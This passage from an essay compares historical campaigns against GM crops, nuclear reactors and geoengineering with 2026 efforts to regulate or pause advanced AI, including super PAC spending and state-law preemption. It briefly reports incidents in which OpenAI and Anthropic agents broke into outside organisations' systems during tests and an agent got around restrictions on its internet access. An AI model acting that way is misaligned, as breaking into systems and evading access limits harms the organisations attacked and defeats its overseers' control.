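The administration made some attempt to split them. Its order said a future national law should leave in place state rules on child safety, data centres and government purchasing, as Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump’s national AI standard* (2026) notes. That would have given parents and local campaigners much of what they wanted, and left people worried about frontier models without those allies. In March 2026 House leaders considered attaching the override of state laws to a package of children's online safety bills. Garcia told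 Curi that parents would not accept a bad AI law even in return for a good law on children's online safety.

Critics objected that the earlier attempts would have removed state laws without replacing them. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered a 269-page draft that included federal rules. Large developers would have to publish safety plans and hire independent auditors every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. In exchange, states could not regulate how companies build AI for three years, though they could still regulate its use, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). States would therefore temporarily lose the power to regulate AI development, which matters most to people worried about superintelligence.

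The override also had some effect without becoming law. Colorado had passed one of the country's most demanding AI laws in 2024. xAI and the Justice Department sued, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the law with a weaker one based mainly on notifying people. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, says the new version removes important safety and testing requirements (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The lawsuits may not have been decisive, since Colorado's politicians had already argued for two years over whether the law was workable.

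Since the November elections, Trahan has proposed that the federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, override only state laws that are less protective than it is. Obernolte has not agreed to her changes, and she may go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In December, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, still objected to a three-year freeze. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said at a panel described in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). At the same event, a technology industry representative complained that companies already face conflicting state rules, which is a fair objection to leaving all AI regulation to the states.

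Until now the coalition has only had to stop bills. To pass one, it will need 60 votes in a Senate with 56 Democrats, and then either Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

### Three groups of committees

AI companies, their investors and their employees put money into the 2026 congressional races through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The AI super PACs fell into three groups. The table describes them, using figures from *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV Profit, and *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026).

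| Group | Main backers | Aim | Spending | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Light federal rules that override state laws | At least $54 million | 41 of the 48 candidates it backed won |
| Public First | Anthropic, its chief executive and some of its researchers | Binding safety rules | Over $63 million, by its own count | 10 of the 17 candidates it backed won |
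| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | AI company employees, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | Make the AI industry's money a liability for candidates | Much less than the other two | All 10 candidates they opposed lost |

Other totals are lower. Gage gives $72.3 million for all the groups, based on spending on federal candidates reported by 6 November, while Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites a tracker's total of $79 million. Part of the difference is probably spending outside congressional races, such as the $2 million that Leading the Future spent on Florida's election for governor.

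*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the non-profit linked to Public First not to spend the company's donations on elections. Anthropic could still be a bootlegger in Yandle's sense, a supporter of regulation who profits from it, because it already spends heavily on safety and strict rules may burden its competitors more. But its founders argued for such rules before they had much to gain, and a donation doesn't reveal a motive. The committees' choices of candidates are better evidence of how much regulation they wanted. AP's *Cryptocurrency and AI industries tested their influence in Illinois* (2026) reports that both networks opposed progressive candidates in Illinois who favoured relatively heavy regulation.

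About three-quarters of the money went to primaries, where parties choose their candidates and few voters know the names. The largest sum went to a Manhattan district where Alex Bores was running. As a state legislator, he had co-written New York's RAISE Act, which regulates developers of frontier AI. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. In June he lost to Micah Lasher by 39 per cent to 35.

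The victory was awkward for Leading the Future because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and told his supporters that he would take no instructions from either company (Fortune, 2026). Unlike Bores, he supports a moratorium on data centres. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks began. Calvin thinks the backlash nearly elected Bores, but Public First's $15 million could also explain Bores's rise. After the race, many OpenAI employees protested against Brockman's donations, and he withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million.

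### Reading a landslide

Democrats gained more than 40 House seats in November and won the Senate. The Straits Times points out that the president's party usually loses ground in midterm elections, and that voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran. Any group that had mostly opposed Republicans would therefore have looked effective.

Public First backed candidates from both parties because they supported AI safety. Its Democrats won, and most of its Republicans lost. The national swing probably mattered much more than the committee's money, since it seems unlikely that supporting AI safety helps Democrats and hurts Republicans.

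Nine of the ten candidates whom Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together opposed were Republicans. (Gage counts eleven defeats, but both groups had targeted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio.) The tenth, Jimmy Gomez, was a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles, so a swing to the Democrats can't explain his loss. Guardrails Alliance spent heavily against him and gave $300,000 to help his opponent. His defeat is the best single piece of evidence that the group made a difference, but it is one race, and he may have had other weaknesses.

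Leading the Future's 41 winners are equally weak evidence of its influence, because it spent much of its general election money in safe seats and lost all three competitive races it entered. The most expensive was in South Carolina, where its allies spent $4.8 million on Senator Darline Graham, a Republican whom Trump had chosen. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won a state that Trump had carried by 18 points two years earlier. The nickname may have hurt Graham, but Republicans also lost in Texas that night.

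Donors may benefit from supporting a candidate even in a safe seat, because a grateful member of Congress may take their calls. But they can't rely on that gratitude. Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida with Leading the Future's help, later publicly supported state AI rules that its donors oppose.

The AI committees were also small beside other donors. Musk alone spent more than $445 million, and the cryptocurrency industry's committee spent $166 million.

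The exit polls have a similar problem. In NBC's poll, which asked about "AI and data centers" together, 56 per cent of voters called them a crucial or major factor. But the poll asked people to rate one issue, and voters can call many issues major. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* found that data centres were not voters' most crucial concern, and that most Republicans opposed having one nearby but still voted Republican.

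A survey of 1,000 adults in August comes closer to measuring an effect on votes. Of the people who opposed a local data centre, 48 per cent planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25 per cent for the Republican. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, published in Talking Points Memo, reports that the link remained after controlling for party, ideology and demographics. But people who had already turned against Trump may have turned against data centres because he praised them. Among opponents, 28 per cent gave the environment as a reason and only 13 per cent gave a broad distrust of AI or its makers.

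In a CNBC survey that asked directly about a pause, however, 52 per cent of registered voters wanted companies to pause development of advanced AI until Congress passes rules, and 32 per cent wanted them to continue, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. The questions differ, but support for a pause was almost the same as in survey estimates from the 2023 debate, even though AI became much less popular in the three years between.

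### Do warnings about extinction distract people?

Critics of the 2023 letter argued that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does, such as biased decisions. If they are right, researchers who fear superintelligence make bad partners for people who campaign against wrongful arrests or job losses.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi report three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Participants were generally much more worried about present harms than about catastrophe.

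This is good evidence against the distraction argument, at least for what individuals think just after reading a headline. It doesn't show whether extinction warnings take up the limited time of journalists and legislators, or which message gets people to act. To test the latter, researchers would have to randomly assign people to read messages about extinction, jobs, children or corporate wrongdoing, then record who signed, donated or voted.

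The committees, funded by AI companies and investors, ran advertisements that hardly mentioned AI. Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) describes one that quoted Trump praising a Republican from Utah and another that praised a Democrat from Oregon for standing up to drug companies. In Illinois, the advertisements promised resistance to Trump. Candidates on the other side, such as Andrews, talked about the industry constantly. Presumably both sides had concluded that voters disliked the industry.

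### Laws, pauses and promises

Campaigners have won some laws. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill by SB 53's author, Scott Wiener, in 2024. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar aims to SB 53. Both laws set conditions on companies without stopping them from building anything. Advocates working with legislators deserve most of the credit for these laws. The security incidents of 2026 can't explain them, because both were enacted earlier.

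The 99–1 vote also came before those incidents. The survival of state laws is probably the clearest success of a broad coalition, although Colorado's law ended up much weaker.

The company pauses followed security incidents involving the companies' own AI systems. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. It paused more work in September after another agent got around restrictions on its internet access, and it shelved the release of a new model. Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks after its models broke into other organisations' systems during tests.

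Protesters had been asking for a pause since 2023 without getting one, but OpenAI announced its first within about five weeks of the attack. Incidents therefore explain these pauses much better than campaigns do. The pauses were also narrower than what PauseAI wants, because each company chose what to stop and when to restart. Campaigners may have influenced how the companies responded, since a pause was by then a familiar idea and employees were pressing their managers.

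The promises that followed are harder to attribute. Over the weekend before the September assembly, several AI leaders endorsed a slower pace of development. On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. By then the companies faced alarm over the break-ins, hostile voters and an election five weeks away. The accord is voluntary, and Trump said on the same day that he would never "stifle" AI.

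## What the successful and failed campaigns have in common

The table compares 18 campaigns, from GM food to data centres. Most used more than one frame, but the table lists only the most prominent.

| Case | Partners | Demand | Main frame | Who could stop it | Result | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM food, Western Europe | Environmental and consumer groups, small farmers, churches, Greens in office | Explicit from some groups, conditional from governments | Injustice and risk | Supermarkets, national governments | Market closed | Six years without approvals; farmers still grow very little |
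| GM labelling, California | Consumer campaigners | Conditional | Injustice (right to know) | Voters | Lost in 2012 | – |
| Sterile seed | RAFI, head of the Rockefeller Foundation | Explicit | Injustice | Seed companies | Companies gave it up | Since 1999 |
| GM wheat, Canada | Farm groups, Wheat Board, Greenpeace | Explicit | Lost exports, corporate control | Monsanto and its customers | Monsanto shelved it in 2004 | At least 14 years |
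| Bt cotton, India | A farmers' union, activists | Explicit | Injustice | Government, and farmers in practice | Lost | – |
| Bt aubergine, India | State governments, activists | Conditional | Risk | Environment minister | Moratorium | Since 2010 |
| Golden Rice, Philippines | Farmers' network, Greenpeace, children's alliance | Conditional | Risk, lack of consultation | Courts | Court revoked permits | Since 2024, under appeal |
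| Wyhl reactor | Winegrowers, academics, Alsatians | Explicit | Injustice, love of the region | State government, courts | Cancelled | Permanent |
| Brokdorf reactor | Citizens' groups, radical left | Explicit | Risk, fear of a police state | State government, courts | Lost after a delay | – |
| German phase-out | Greens, later the SPD | Explicit | Risk | Federal parliament | All reactors closed by 2023 | Still in force |
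| French reactors | Local residents, CFDT union | Explicit | Defence of the coast (Plogoff) | Central government | Plogoff cancelled, national programme built | Most reactors still run |
| Seabrook reactors | Clamshell Alliance, electricity customers | Explicit | Injustice | NRC, state legislature | One cancelled, one built | The other still runs |
| California's reactor law | Anti-nuclear voters, legislators | Conditional | Risk, defended in court as cost | Legislature | Moratorium | Since 1976 |
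| Shoreham reactor | Neighbours, county, governor, electricity customers | Explicit | Risk, later unfair bills | County and state | Finished plant closed | Permanent |
| SCoPEx | Saami Council, environmental groups | Explicit | Injustice | Space corporation, Harvard | Flight and project dropped | Since 2021 |
| State geoengineering bans | Believers in chemtrails, state legislators | Explicit | Injustice | State legislatures | Bans | Since 2024 |
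| Police face recognition | Civil liberties, racial justice and migrant groups | Explicit for city use | Injustice | City councils | Bans in over a dozen cities | Most survive |
| Data centres | Neighbours, electricity customers | Explicit against buildings | Unfair bills | Local officials, voters | Many projects stopped, most construction continues | Too early to tell |

Campaigners won 12 of these disputes, lost three and got part of what they wanted in the other three. Campaigns in general surely succeed less often, since few historians study those that fail early. A reader pointed out to Harrison that quick victories can also disappear from the record, because a technology that protesters stopped early may later look as if it would never have worked.

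### Outright opposition and accusations

Eight of the 13 campaigns that demanded an outright stop won, as did three of the four that only set conditions. There are far too few campaigns here to show which demand works better, but some did win without opposing the technology outright. California's reactor law, India's moratorium on Bt aubergine and the judgment against Golden Rice all set conditions. Opponents of Bt cotton and the Brokdorf reactor demanded a complete stop and failed.

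But the conditions that halted a technology were very hard to meet. California required a permanent waste store that still does not exist, and the Philippine court required near certainty. When companies could meet a condition, as with Virginia's accuracy standard for face recognition, the technology went ahead. So whether anyone can meet a condition matters more than whether a campaign calls its demand a ban.

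Outright opponents may also have helped to produce conditional halts. Greenpeace wanted GM food off the European market while ministers asked for labels, and California's legislature passed its reactor law partly to give voters an alternative to a stricter one. In both places, officials could stop the technology and still look moderate. This explanation is plausible but unproven, since officials might have acted without pressure from outright opponents.

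Harrison makes the fullest case for injustice frames in *Go mobilize lessons from GM protests for pausing AI*, his longer study of the GM dispute. He spent 70 to 80 hours on the history and surveyed six historians. He argues that opponents thought mainly about whether GM food was morally acceptable, and that campaigners attacked particular companies, with nicknames such as "Monsatan". In his shorter post, he adds that SCoPEx attracted so much press because reporters could present it as Indigenous people against a rich university backed by Bill Gates.

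But activists accused Monsanto just as fiercely over Bt cotton and lost, and the Clamshell Alliance's accusations did not stop Seabrook from opening. In European focus groups, people worried about the danger of GM food because they distrusted the authorities, so we can't separate the effect of accusation from the effect of risk in that case. A fair comparison would also need more campaigns that talked only about risk. The Brokdorf campaign comes closest, and it lost, but that may be because the police there had learned from Wyhl.

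The best frame seems to depend on who is deciding. Campaigns that won mostly by arguing about risk persuaded officials who needed a technical or legal reason, such as the Philippine judges, the Indian minister and the county legislators at Shoreham. Accusations worked better on organisations that feared for their reputation, such as Monsanto over sterile seed and Harvard over its balloon. Accusations may be useless in court, where even a sincere reason can fail on legal grounds, as when Vermont lost its case against a reactor because its legislators had talked about radiation. A campaign may therefore need an injustice frame to recruit supporters and a different argument for the person who decides.

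### Partners with a veto

*Go mobilize lessons from GM protests for pausing AI* also claims that diverse protests are more likely to succeed. Many of the winning coalitions were broad, but some campaigns mainly needed one particular partner. The Canadian Wheat Board knew that customers would refuse GM wheat, Suffolk County controlled the emergency services around Shoreham, and Harvard felt unable to override the Saami Council. Alameda's city council stopped the cloud-brightening test there with hardly any coalition behind it. About 100,000 people demonstrated at Brokdorf and 20,000 at Seabrook, but reactors still opened at both sites.

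Somebody must have stopped every project that ended, so it would be circular to conclude that campaigns win when they have a partner with a veto. A fairer test is whether the campaign had that partner before it won. The Wheat Board had been in the coalition against GM wheat for nearly three years when Monsanto gave way, and Suffolk County had refused to plan an evacuation six years before the final deal to close Shoreham. The Saami Council is a weaker example because it had no legal power over the flight.

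A single powerful partner was enough only for fairly small targets, such as a reactor, an experiment or a crop. Germany's nuclear phase-out required the Greens to enter government, the SPD to change its position and voters to punish a government that had reversed course. Closing the European market to GM food required action by both supermarkets and ministers. In the local votes on data centres, the public holds the veto, so a broad coalition is itself a powerful partner.

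### Trigger events

Campaigns against sterile seed, Canadian GM wheat, the Wyhl reactor, SCoPEx and Golden Rice all won without a trigger event comparable to BSE or Fukushima. California passed its reactor law nearly three years before Three Mile Island, and San Francisco banned police face recognition a year before the murder of George Floyd. A trigger event also doesn't guarantee success, since France kept its reactors after Chernobyl.

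Such events mattered more when a campaign wanted to change policy for a whole country or continent. BSE preceded Europe's turn against GM food, and within months of Fukushima, Germany settled on a final date for closing its reactors. Only Fukushima was what AI safety researchers call a "warning shot", an event that shows that a technology can itself cause harm. In reply to a reader, Harrison argued that campaigners could use the events of the late 1990s partly because they had been organising since the 1980s.

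Korzekwa notes that opponents of nuclear power still often cite Fukushima, and sees two possible reasons. The accident may have changed the technology's prospects, or people who already opposed reactors may find a memorable disaster useful. He doesn't know how to separate these effects. Both seem to have been at work in Germany, where the anti-nuclear movement was decades old but the chancellor reversed her policy within days of the accident.

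### What refusal would have cost

Some of these technologies might have failed without any campaign. Cost best explains the collapse in American reactor orders, and a cheaper offer from France helped end the plant at Wackersdorf. Cost explains much less about GM seed, whose sales were growing quickly when Europe rejected it.

Lack of benefit to users explains more of the campaigns' success. European shoppers gained almost nothing from GM soya, and farmers gained nothing from sterile seed. Indian cotton growers, by contrast, wanted Bt cotton enough to plant it illegally. Supporters of Golden Rice promised a large benefit to children, but its history suggests that a technology needs users who can act on their wishes as well as gain from it.

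Cheap substitutes also made a technology easier to refuse, as the supermarkets' different treatment of GM ingredients and GM animal feed suggests. Harrison describes a similar case with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators. In 1974 environmental groups publicised evidence that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, and the first American bans followed a few years later. A Friends of the Earth boycott helped win the British aerosol industry's support for regulation. By the mid-1980s the chemical company DuPont had realised that worldwide limits would create a profitable market for substitutes it could make. Like Yandle's bootleggers, it supported the restrictions, which were agreed in the 1987 Montreal Protocol.

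An open political system gives campaigners more opportunities to intervene, which helps to explain why West Germans stopped more reactors than the French. But the United States is also open by Kitschelt's measure, and its farmers adopted GM crops within a few years. Companies can use these opportunities too. *Go mobilize lessons from GM protests for pausing AI* cites a study in which companies and citizens' groups in Europe both succeeded in about 60 per cent of their lobbying, while in the United States companies succeeded in 89 per cent and citizens' groups in 40 per cent.

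These explanations work partly through the same people as the campaigns did, because they affect how much those with the power to refuse a technology would lose by refusing it. The supermarkets, the Swedish Space Corporation and Tennessee's legislators gave up almost nothing. Indian farmers would have lost a crop they wanted, and the voters of Harwood would have lost tax revenue. The German phase-out and Shoreham each cost billions, but most of that burden fell on electricity customers and people who breathed coal smoke, not on the officials who made the decisions. This pattern fits most of the cases in the table, but it was drawn from them, so a proper test would need new cases.

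It would also explain why early campaigns had an advantage. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that regulation can prevent innovation much more easily than it can stop an existing technology from spreading, because once a technology exists, others can copy the design and see its uses. Refusing a technology also becomes more expensive as it gains users. Shoreham and the German phase-out show that late campaigns can win too, but that their victories cost much more.

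### Harrison's estimates

Harrison tried to quantify the influence of protest, which he defined broadly to include open letters and public advocacy. Each range is his estimate of how many percentage points protest added to the chance of the outcome.

| Outcome | Effect of protest, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Stronger British climate targets, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Cancellation of SCoPEx | 30–60 |
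| European GM moratorium | 30–50 |
| President Reagan's turn towards a nuclear freeze, 1980s | 20–40 |
| Cancellation of SPICE | 10–30 |
| German nuclear phase-out | 10–30 |
| First national bans on CFCs | 5–25 |
| Later nuclear arms treaties | 5–15 |
| Kazakhstan giving up nuclear weapons | 5–15 |
| Sweden giving up its nuclear weapons programme | 1–15 |
| Stricter international rules on CFCs from 1990 | 1–10 |

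The GM estimate draws on his longer study, but he spent only two to four hours on each of the other cases. He dates the Saami Council's letter to February 2022, a year late, and mistakes like this are to be expected in work done that quickly. He also looked for cases in which protest might have helped, so the list can't show how often protest fails.

The most serious criticism came from a reader, Jobst Heitzig, who objected to Harrison's original formula. Harrison had subtracted the chance of success without protest from 100 per cent, as though protest had made success certain. If a halt had a 40 per cent chance without protest and a 70 per cent chance with it, protest added 30 points, but the formula would give 60. Harrison accepted the point and changed the definition, but he did not say whether he had recalculated the figures, which are all too high if he had not.

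His ranking is more useful than his exact numbers. He seems right that protest mattered more to SCoPEx than to SPICE, where a patent dispute was at least as important. His range for SCoPEx may be too low if it refers only to the Swedish flight, which Harvard and the space corporation dropped within five weeks of the letter.

### What the statistics found

Giugni (2007), in *Useless Protest?*, studied protests in aggregate instead of judging one case at a time. He counted the American environmental, anti-nuclear and peace protests reported in the Sunday and Monday editions of the *New York Times* from 1975 to 1995. He compared each year's total with changes in policy a year later, measured by spending on the environment and defence, the nuclear share of electricity and the number of reactor construction permits.

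Giugni found some evidence that protest changes policy when politicians and the public are supportive at the same time. The Environmental Protection Agency's share of the federal budget tended to grow faster when protest coincided with both kinds of support. The nuclear share of electricity tended to grow more slowly when anti-nuclear protest coincided with public opposition to reactors. He found no evidence that protest changes policy by itself, or by first winning over politicians or the public. Defence spending even tended to rise after years with many peace protests.

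The nuclear result is weak. It was significant only at the 10% level, at which one test in ten would find a link by chance, and Giugni found no such effect on construction permits. He had about 16 yearly observations and did not control for other factors, such as slowing growth in electricity demand. A year is also a short time for protest to affect nuclear output, because reactors took many years to build. In the same data, high public opposition to new reactors tended to precede an increase in permits, which can hardly be a response to public opinion, so some of the other links may be just as accidental.

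Giugni and Yamasaki (2009), in *The Policy Impact of Social Movements*, reanalysed this evidence together with data from Italy and Switzerland. They identified 30 periods of unusually strong or weak protest and looked for combinations of protest, public opinion and political allies that preceded a change in policy. Protest alone was never enough to change policy. By their coding, policy moved in the campaigners' direction after five of the 14 periods of strong protest and six of the 16 periods of weak protest. Environmental movements did much better when protest was strong, with changes after three of their four strong periods and none of their five weak ones.

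The nuclear cases fit Giugni's explanation poorly. Italy turned against nuclear power after Chernobyl, although few parties in its parliament had opposed it before. Swiss voters approved a ten-year moratorium in 1990, when the protest movement had largely faded. Public opinion was hostile to nuclear power in both countries. In the United States, protest was strong between 1977 and 1979, when the largest actions at Seabrook took place, and campaigners had public support and political allies, yet policy did not change within five years. The results also depend heavily on how the study codes each case. It treats Italy in 1986 as lacking political allies when it compares nuclear movements, but as having them when it compares countries.

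Better data would not fully settle whether protests changed policy. According to a review of Giugni's book *Social Protest and Policy Change*, the events that provoke a movement also put pressure on officials and change public opinion, so policy might have changed without the protests. National statistics are also of little use for studying single projects, where partners with a veto made the clearest difference.

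### Technologies left unused

People sometimes hold back from a valuable technology even when there is little or no campaign against it. AI Impacts, a research group, collects examples in which someone could have gained from a technology but gave it up because it might harm others. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* studies when such concerns can outweigh large incentives. The group has looked at geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine.

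Korzekwa, who summarised the project's lessons, writes that challenge trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month. But nobody ran one for covid until regulators had approved several vaccines tested in the usual way. Earlier trials had caused a public backlash that led to strict ethical rules, which review boards still enforced decades later. A campaign may therefore achieve most when it changes what a profession considers acceptable, because the profession itself then refuses what the campaign opposes.

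Scientists have the most influence over such norms while a field is small. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) says that opposition from most climate scientists made geoengineering research harder to fund. That norm could also weaken quickly. In the two years after Paul Crutzen's 2006 article, the number of papers on geoengineering grew more than twentyfold.

Korzekwa also points out that regulators take the blame if they approve something harmful, get little credit if they approve something useful, and are unlikely to face consequences for blocking a good product. This would help explain why arguments about uncertainty worked so well on the officials who stopped Bt aubergine and Golden Rice.

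His main doubt about the three cases is whether anyone had a strong incentive to pursue the technology. It is hard to see who could have charged the world for solar geoengineering, and much of the benefit of nuclear power is cleaner air, which a utility can't sell. GM seed is a better test, because Monsanto was already making money from it when Europe refused it. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists GM crops only as a plausible case that the group had not yet investigated.

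## Which lessons carry over to advanced AI

GM seed was also the basis for Harrison's 2023 advice to AI protesters. He thought it resembled AI more closely than nuclear power did, because powerful companies were selling it at a profit and it had never caused an accident like Fukushima. He concluded that protests could bring about a temporary halt to AI development in the United States within about five years, but probably wouldn't, because hardly any politicians wanted a pause.

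### Harrison's advice, three years later

Protesters in 2023 carried slogans such as "10% chance of extinction is too high". When they blamed anything, it was often capitalism, the arms race or "Moloch", a nickname for competition that pushes people into doing things none of them want. Harrison thought this was a mistake, because people don't get angry at an abstraction. He advised protesters to accuse the companies instead, for example by pointing out that chief executives who say AI might kill everyone are building it anyway, or that a few executives are deciding on behalf of all humanity.

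Campaigners now do this routinely, as the Pro-Human Declaration shows. The charge of hypocrisy became easier to make in September 2026, when several AI leaders endorsed a slower pace while their companies kept developing new models. But executives can reply that no company is able to slow down much alone, which puts the blame back on the arms race.

Harrison also recommended an alliance with artists, whom he compared to Yandle's bootleggers. Hollywood's writers and actors had just been on strike, partly over AI, and artists had filed six copyright lawsuits. He thought that if the artists won, companies might have to remove artistic work from their training data, which would make frontier models harder to build. The actors' union has since endorsed the declaration, so part of the alliance exists. The lawsuits look less promising as a way to slow AI, because a rich company can pay. In 2025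 Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement with authors over pirated books and continued training models.

He expected boycotts to achieve little because OpenAI had lost about $540 million in 2022 and was clearly not seeking short-term profit, people used AI in too many products to avoid it, and many models were free. The first reason is weaker now that AI companies depend more on paying customers, especially businesses, but the other two still hold.

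Some of his other premises are out of date. He cited valuations of about $30 billion for OpenAI and $5 billion for Anthropic, whereas the Port Washington campus for OpenAI and Oracle alone is a $15 billion project. He also believed that AI companies spent no more on politics than biotechnology companies had, and he put the biotechnology companies' spending on American lobbying at over $140 million between 1998 and 2003. He warned that the balance might change quickly. In 2026 the committees on both sides of the AI dispute spent more than $70 million on a single set of congressional elections, although election spending isn't the same as lobbying.

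The lack of political allies, which he considered the biggest obstacle, is now less serious. Governors have paused data centres, and the announced speakers at September's Pro-Human Assembly ranged from Bernie Sanders to Steve Bannon. But most officials who want restrictions seem to want conditions on companies or fewer data centres, and few have called for a halt to training.

Harrison also had no serious AI incident to discuss. He imagined an AI trying to hack a data centre as an example of one that might alarm the public. OpenAI's agents did something very similar in July 2026, when they broke into Hugging Face. Companies paused some of their work after the break-in, much faster than European supermarkets had reacted to BSE, but they set the terms of the pauses themselves.

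His advice deserves less confidence than his history of GM crops, since he spent only about ten hours on the research behind it.

### Where the comparison could fail

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, argues in *The Coming Wave* that technologies with many uses always spread in the end. The Ottoman Empire resisted the printing press until 1727 and Japan shut out foreign technology for almost 300 years, but both eventually gave in. Harrison replies that even a short delay might give people enough time to make AI safe. He adds that a handful of large companies build frontier AI, whereas individual inventors developed the printing press and the telephone. A few companies are presumably easier to find and regulate than individual inventors.

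One of Harrison's readers objected that AI is "more like railroads", because companies expect enormous profits and governments think their countries need it to compete. Harrison thought this went too far but agreed that railways would be worth studying. The objection has some force, but it combines several differences that are easier to judge separately.

Nuclear weapons are the closest parallel to rivalry between states over advanced AI. Sweden worked towards a bomb from the 1940s but formally abandoned the effort in 1968. Its leaders doubted that a small arsenal would deter anyone, the cost competed with the welfare state, and the ruling Social Democrats risked splitting over it. Kazakhstan inherited Soviet warheads in 1991 and had given them up by 1995, with American money and technical help. A movement led by the poet Olzhas Suleimenov had already forced the Soviet authorities to cancel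 11 of the 18 nuclear tests scheduled for 1989. In the United States, campaigners for a nuclear freeze collected several million signatures and won referendums in nine states. President Reagan had suggested that the Soviets were manipulating the protesters, but he began telling the protesters that he was on their side.

So governments can give up a technology that their rivals have. But Sweden and Kazakhstan were not leading the arms race, and the superpowers agreed only to reductions that bound them both. American AI campaigners would probably also need to demand an agreement with China. Rivalry also makes criticism harder at home. Low interviewed staff of environmental and digital groups for *How are environmental non-governmental organizations setting the agenda on artificial intelligence governance?* (2026), and one said that since European industrial policy had become tied to AI infrastructure,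 it was very hard to ask whether anyone needs so much computing.

Fossil fuels are the closest comparison to AI as a widely used technology, since they supply about 84 per cent of the world's energy. Harrison thinks Extinction Rebellion brought Britain's net-zero pledge forward by one to three years, which changed the pace of the transition without taking away anyone's car. A halt to training new models would likewise leave people with the AI they already use. Taking away a product people like is harder, as the trade in illegal Bt cotton showed. When Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023, downloads of software that could get around the block reportedly rose by 400 per cent.

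Germany's nuclear phase-out is the best guide to whether money already invested protects a technology from a campaign. The reactors' owners lost the profits they had expected from longer operating lives, and one of them, Vattenfall, sought €4.7 billion in compensation. The reactors closed anyway, so the sunk capital made the campaign's victory more expensive but did not prevent it. AI companies may be more exposed in one respect, because AI chips become outdated within several years, while a reactor can run for 40 years or more. The companies must therefore keep raising money, and campaigners can try to stop the next investment.

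A more serious problem is that development may move elsewhere. Europe refused GM crops while American farmers planted tens of millions of hectares. European campaigners could reasonably call that a victory, but a similar outcome would be a defeat for people who fear superintelligence, because the danger would not stay in the country that built it. Even data centres often move to another county after a refusal. The Montreal Protocol on CFCs comes closest to a worldwide refusal, but companies had substitutes to sell. Harrison's reader wanted narrow AI systems to remain legal, and these might partly substitute for more general ones.

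AI campaigners also have sympathisers inside the companies, whereas opponents of GM crops had no allies at Monsanto. Protest divided executives at the German drug firms, which is a rough parallel. A closer one is Google, where about 3,000 employees signed a letter in 2018 against Project Maven, which analysed drone video for the US military. Google decided not to renew the contract. Harrison was unsure whether confrontation would drive sympathetic employees away. So far it hasn't obviously done so, since some AI company employees have paid for campaigns against their own industry's political spending. Companies can also use their safety staff to look responsible while carrying on as before, which critics quoted by Transformer call "safetywashing".

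Timing may matter more than any of these. Another reader pointed out that people used GM crops, CFCs and nuclear weapons before restricting them, but that waiting until a sufficiently advanced AI is in use might be too late. Solar geoengineering is the best precedent for refusing a technology before use, and the main target of that campaign was a university. Harrison suggests that the best time to protest against AI may have been the 2010s, when universities still dominated the research.

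### Who could refuse

The table lists those who might refuse AI as British supermarkets refused GM ingredients and the Swedish Space Corporation refused Harvard's balloon.

| Who | What they could stop | What refusing would cost them | Closest earlier case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local councils | A data centre on their land | Tax revenue, construction work | Suffolk County at Shoreham |
| Electricity suppliers and their regulators | A grid connection, or cheap terms for one | A very large customer | New Hampshire's ban on charging customers for unfinished reactors |
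| Insurers | Cover for companies that build or use risky systems | Some premiums | Insurers that would not fully cover reactor accidents |
| Chip makers | The supply of new computing power | Much of their income | DuPont, before it had substitutes for CFCs |
| American states | Some uses of AI, and data centres | Jobs and revenue, in states that have the companies | California's reactor law |
| Employees | Particular projects, or the work of a whole team | Pay and shares | Google staff against Project Maven |

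The groups that would lose least by refusing to cooperate generally have little power to stop advanced AI. A council, for example, can turn away only one building. The makers of advanced AI chips are so few that they could stop almost everything, but they would have to give up sales of their best product. Only a government could realistically make them refuse, as the United States has done with some sales to China. Harrison's hope for an American pause was based on this control over hardware.

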